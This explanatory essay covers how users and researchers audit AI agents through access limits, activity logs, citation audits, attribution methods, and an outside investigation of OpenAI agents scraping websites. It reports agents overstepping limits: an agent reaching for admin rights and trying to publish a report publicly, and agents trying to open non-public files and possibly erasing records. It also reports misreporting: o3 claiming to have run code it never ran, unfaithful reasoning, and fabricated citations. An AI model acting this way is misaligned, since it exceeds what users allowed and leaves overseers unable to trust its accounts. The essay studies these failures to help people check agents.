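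Each limit also rules out less than it may appear to. A read-only mailbox can't send anything, but the agent can still copy what it finds there into a tool that can send it. Agents also sometimes try to get more access than the user intended. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and auto mode stopped it.

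Developers can set such limits however capable the model is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy in general is a design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. A very capable model can run in a product that only drafts emails and leaves the user to send them. But limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

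Limiting an agent's access can also cause surprises. An agent with little access runs into more failures, and agents often do odd things right after a failure. When an upload to one of Anthropic's internal drives failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. ChatGPT's simulated leaf chart was also a response to limited access. A user who narrows an agent's access should therefore also tell it to stop and report when it reaches a limit. The agent may not follow this instruction, but if it does, the user can expect it to stop instead of searching for workarounds.

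## What activity records, citations and the agent's own account reveal

A user who didn't foresee what an agent would do can still try to find out afterwards. The product may have kept a record, the answer may contain links, and the user can ask the agent what it did.

### What a complete activity record would contain

A complete activity record would let someone who wasn't there rebuild the history h_t at every step, so it would have to include text that the user never typed or saw. The table compares such a record for the train question with an invented but ordinary reply that gives the fare and one link.

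| Part of the run | Complete record | Reply with one link |
|---|---|---|
| Opening context, h_0 | The question, the maker's instructions, the tool descriptions, the model's version | The question |
| Search, a_0 | The exact query and the time | Perhaps a note that the agent searched |
| Results, o_0 | Everything the search returned, including the reseller's old price | Nothing |
| Fare page, o_1 | The page as it was at that moment | A link to the page as it is now |
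| Reply, a_2 | The text, with each claim tied to the passage behind it | The text |

For an action that changes something, the record would also need the account and permission the agent used, who or what approved the step, and the state before and after. Matt Robb had the timestamped messages from his keyboard sale, but no entry showing that "always allow" was the reason Muse hadn't asked him.

A log of actions isn't enough to check a long answer. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it. A developer could use W3C PROV, a web standard for describing things, activities and whoever carried them out, to record that an agent opened a page and then wrote a report. The paper proposes that the record also show how the page bears on the report's claims and point out any contradictions. In the train example, the user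 would then see that the reseller's price differed from the operator's.

A complete record of an agent's activity can be too long to check carefully and can expose sensitive information. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 took in about 41,000 tokens per question, the length of a short book, and users already miss important notices in much shorter logs. A complete record also copies whatever the agent read. If a coding assistant prints a machine's passwords, as one did during a routine code review, the record will contain them too.

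### What thirty products show

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, was published in February 2026 and documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build agents. The index has 45 fields for each agent, covering matters such as its tools, approval rules and safety tests. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields.

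On records of what an agent has done, they found that

- 10 agents provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning
- 6 show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces
- 12 provide no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit.

These groups may overlap, and the measures behind them aren't quite the same, since a platform can meter usage without keeping a trace of any single run. For many of the business platforms, the public documents didn't make clear whether anyone could monitor an individual run.

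Staufer and colleagues used only public information, such as documentation, websites and demos. They created accounts to look at some of the interfaces but ran no experiments on how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded at all, and companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some products may therefore show users more than the index records, and some will have changed since. The index is still better evidence than any one company's description of its own product.

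In ChatGPT, users type into the same box to ask a question that the model answers in a sentence and to make a request that sends the agent to fill in forms on websites. Staufer and colleagues also warn in the index that users may not anticipate when a request will trigger consequential actions. A user who thinks they got an answer has no reason to look for a list of actions afterwards.

Even a detailed trace can be incomplete. Hu and colleagues found in the TREK study that some search services hide their results. A product's indication that it ran a search is also not always reliable.

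### Working links to pages that don't support the text

Most users will look at the citations before any other record. A quick click shows whether a cited page exists and is on the right topic, but users have to read the page to check that it contains the claim.

At the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports, using a pool of 130 questions. A program extracted each claim with its link and opened the page. A judge model then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

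| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Suppose a user clicks on five links in a report by GPT-5.4 and only glances at the pages. If the citations are independent, the chance that all five pages are on topic is 0.937^5, or 72%, but the chance that all five support their claims is 0.477^5, or about 2%. So the user will usually be reassured, even though about half of the report's citations don't support their claims.

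The scoring rules probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. If a paragraph of four sentences ends with one link, the program applies the link to all four, even if it is the source for only the last. The judge also scores each claim against one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages can fail twice. Onweller and colleagues call their last measure factual accuracy, but a claim missing from the cited page may still be true.

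Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching a model could do. When GPT-5.4 could make at most two tool calls, the cited pages supported 78.6% of its claims. The share fell to 45.9% with ten calls and 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic throughout. The researchers think the models mix up which fact came from which source as the material piles up. Longer research may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. With only two models tested, the size of the effect is uncertain, but support fell for both, so users have the most to check after a long search.

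Other audits report different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system reached only 65% on citation quality. The products, questions and scoring rules differ, so none of these figures is a general error rate for research agents.

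Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to maximise. *DeepTRACE* (2025) pairs it with a measure of how much of the available support an answer cites:

accuracy = correct citations / all citations in the answer

thoroughness = correct citations / all pairs in which a source supports a statement

In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct. There are ten pairs of a statement in the answer and a source that supports it, so the answer scores 4/7, or 57%, for accuracy and 4/10, or 40%, for thoroughness. If it had kept only one of the correct citations, it would have scored 100% for accuracy and 10% for thoroughness, and its reader would have had only that citation to check.

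### Finding the step where a citation went wrong

A research agent is often several agents in a chain. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. When a citation in the report is wrong, the reader can't tell which of them caused it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, worked this out for three open-source systems, whose complete logs they could read. They started from a faulty sentence in the final report and put these questions to a judge model:

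1. Does the material this agent received support the sentence? If not, the agent made something up.
2. Does the sentence still hold if one ignores material that had no citation? If not, the agent relied on something it couldn't attribute.
3. Does the sentence have citations, and do they cover the material it rests on? If not, the agent dropped them along the way.

If a sentence passed all these tests, they moved to the agent that had written the supporting passage and started again. They stopped when they found an error or reached an original web page.

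In Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported only 58.7% of the claims that needed support. The orchestrator, which writes the final reports, caused 84.7% of the errors in them. The agents that wrote the notes made mistakes more often, in 70.8% of their sampled sentences compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's, but much of what they write never reaches the report.

About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were in citations, not content. It had been given material that supported the sentence but failed to link the sentence correctly to its source. So a failed citation in an AI-Q report often belongs to a sentence that the agent had some basis for. In a report from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, the agent probably had no such basis. Made-up content accounted for 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit's final reports, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented,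 precise statistic to a real source. Only 7.1% of its claims had the support they needed. Its reports still scored about as well for overall quality as those of MS-Agent, the third system, so a reader couldn't have spotted the problem from their quality.

MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the internal numbers of its own notes. A developer with the log could look those numbers up, but a user could not.

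The judge model is only moderately reliable. It agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so the totals are more reliable than the verdict on any one sentence. The diagnosis was still useful. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of 50 questions, though each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller. Nobody could have run this analysis from the reports alone, and most commercial products give users only the report.

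### What the agent tells the user about its own work

An agent asked what it did will answer fluently, but the answer may be false. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 described running code to get its answers, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT, although it had no tool for running code. In another conversation, the model gave the user a large prime number that it said it had tested with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake.

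This can happen because, in the loop, an agent's account of its past steps is just another action drawn from π(a | h_t), and nothing forces it to match those steps. If the history contains a tool call and its result, the model can simply describe them. If it doesn't, the model may fill the gap with what people usually write in that situation, and programmers often write that they ran something on their laptop. Transluce suggested another cause, specific to reasoning models. OpenAI removed the model's private reasoning from the history after each turn, so when a user asked how the model had arrived at an answer, it no longer had the information to reply accurately. Training may have rewarded a confident answer over an admission that this information was missing.

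An agent's claims about what it did are easy to check if the user has the tool trace. If the trace contains no call to a code interpreter, the agent didn't run any code. Claims about its reasons are much harder to check, because the log doesn't record why the model preferred one hotel to another.

Anthropic researchers tested such claims in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also from 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so the detail in an explanation isn't evidence that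 it is frank.

In an agent, a fetched page or a tool's description could take the place of the hint. An agent might choose a booking service because its description contains the words "should be called whenever possible", then justify the choice to the user by citing the service's wide selection, which may be real but was not the reason.

A model may also lack any access to how it produced an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another Anthropic study from 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model had probably learned to add and to explain addition from different examples.

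All these models are old now, and a hint in an exam question is an artificial test. Current models may disclose more in their reasoning. But the results affect how much a user should conclude from the visible reasoning that ten of the agents in the index display. An agent very likely used any page its reasoning mentions, but it may also have used pages the reasoning leaves out.

### Measuring influence by removing a source

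Removing a source and seeing whether the answer changes avoids the need to ask the model. For an answer y and a set of sources S, the influence of source i is

I(i) = log p(y | S) − log p(y | S without i)

Here p is the probability that the model gives y when given those sources. A score of zero means that removing the source makes no difference, and a negative score means that the source made the answer less likely.

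Suppose the agent has three pages when it replies that the train costs €30. Page A is the operator's, page B comes from a travel site that copied the operator's fare, and page C gives last month's price of €24. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Pages the model has | Probability of "€30" | Influence of the missing pages |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 | |
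| B and C | 0.88 | A: log(0.90/0.88) = 0.02 |
| A and C | 0.89 | B: log(0.90/0.89) = 0.01 |
| A and B | 0.95 | C: log(0.90/0.95) = −0.05 |
| C only | 0.05 | A and B together: log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 |

The model would almost never have answered €30 if both A and B had been missing. But each page's individual score is close to zero, because when one is missing, the other still supplies the fare. By these scores, the outdated page had the largest effect. Pages will often score too low for this reason on the web, where sites constantly copy from one another.

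One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each page's contribution over every possible order of adding the pages. To shorten the calculation, this example keeps C in place throughout. Adding A before B raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.89, a contribution of 2.88 in natural-log units. Adding A after B raises it from 0.88 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.02. A's average is 1.45. The same calculation gives B 1.44, and the two scores add up to the joint effect of 2.89.

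Testing every combination of sources is impractical because n sources have 2^n possible combinations, which is more than a million for 20 pages. *ContextCite*, a method from researchers at MIT, instead removes random sets of sources a few dozen times, records how likely the original answer is each time, and fits a simple model that gives every source a weight. When two sources contain the same information, some of the random sets leave out both, which shows the effect of removing them together.

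Removing a page and rerunning the agent can show whether the page influenced the answer, which a citation audit can't. If the model would have stated a fact anyway and retrieved a page only to cite it, the page supports the claim but didn't influence the answer. A page the model didn't cite may have had a large influence. Neither test can establish that the answer is true, because a false page can both support the claim and determine the answer.

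Few users could do any of this. Commercial products seldom show probabilities, and they don't let the user delete one page from the agent's history. A user could ask again and tell the agent to ignore a website, but the agent's own variation gets in the way. Suppose it answers €30 in 80% of runs with the site and 60% without it. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10) = 0.20,

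which is as large as the difference itself. With a hundred runs of each it would shrink to about 0.06, but nobody asks for a train fare two hundred times.

### Explaining a long run

Removal scores, probes and most other interpretability methods explain a single prediction. They take an input and an output as given and identify which parts of the input or the network were responsible for the output. An agent's run consists of many predictions, and most of the later inputs exist only because of earlier outputs.

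Suppose the agent replies with last month's price of €24. A method that traces the reply to its sources would correctly give all the weight to the reseller's page. But the agent had only that page because its first query left out the date. It may also have decided after one search that it had seen enough. Weighting the pages reveals neither the missing date nor the searches the agent didn't run. The explanation of the last step is accurate but doesn't help the user avoid the mistake next time.

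Removing a page from a long history can also mean two things. One is deleting the page but keeping everything that followed, including a later search for a name the agent found on it. The page's influence then survives in the later text, so its score comes out too low. The other is deleting the page and letting the agent continue from that point, but the agent may find the page again.

Tracing the computations inside a model also takes a lot of work. When Anthropic described its method for doing this in 2025, researchers needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. A run of 200 steps with 100 tokens each involves 20,000 predictions. At two hours each, understanding them would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years, even if each one were as simple as those for the short prompts.

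Researchers have therefore proposed methods that examine a run one step at a time. Hirsch and colleagues work backwards through the log and check each agent's work only against what that agent received, so they don't have to explain the whole run at once. This suits claims in a report, where a reader can check whether a passage supports a sentence, but it works less well for actions such as making a purchase or deleting a file.

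Another approach is to go back to a step, change it and let the run continue. *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper on written reasoning, does this with sentences. It generates many continuations that keep a sentence and many that replace it with one of a different meaning, then compares the final answers. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered one turned out to matter more than most. For an agent, the importance of action a_t for an outcome y would be

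E_t = P(y | h_t, a_t) − P(y | h_t, another action)

Suppose the agent quotes the old fare in 70 of 100 runs that continue from the query without a date, and in 15 of 100 runs that continue from a different query. The query without a date then makes the old fare 55 percentage points more likely, and the user would know to mention the date in the request.

This needs hundreds of runs for every step, and some steps, such as sending an email, can't be repeated just to find out why the agent took them. Developers can replay recorded tool results instead, but once the agent does something different, it requests a page that isn't in the recording. A simulated environment avoids this problem, but the agent may behave differently there.

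### What outsiders couldn't establish about 55 websites

The websites an agent visits keep records too, but these often don't identify the visitor. Only seven of the 30 agents in the index publish stable identifiers and addresses that let sites recognise them, and six identify themselves much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests cryptographically, letting sites verify where they came from.

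In autumn 2026, after reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations, the forensics company Asymmetric Security tried to reconstruct agents' behaviour using only public data. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) describe what their firm found in 48 hours. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the firm listed 55 websites from which the agents had accessed data, most of it public, between March and September.

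The investigators found that the agents had tried to open files that weren't meant for the public. They found no evidence that the attempts had succeeded, but some records that could have contained such evidence were erased or inaccessible, so they couldn't rule out that the agents had also reached sensitive data.

Majid and colleagues also had to guess the agents' task. From the searches, they inferred that it was research on public health and other data, possibly as part of an evaluation. The prompt would have shown what the task was, but a website's logs don't include prompts. One of the firm's founders told the Financial Times that the agents might have been covering their tracks deliberately. Public records can't show whether they were, because a record lost as a side effect of a technique looks the same as one destroyed on purpose.

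When Smalley wrote, no outside experts had confirmed the findings. OpenAI, which could examine far more than the outsiders could, said it was investigating and that much of the activity was routine research with public information. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) to find out how far the unauthorised activity had spread. OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations, though its count and the list of 55 websites may not cover the same events.
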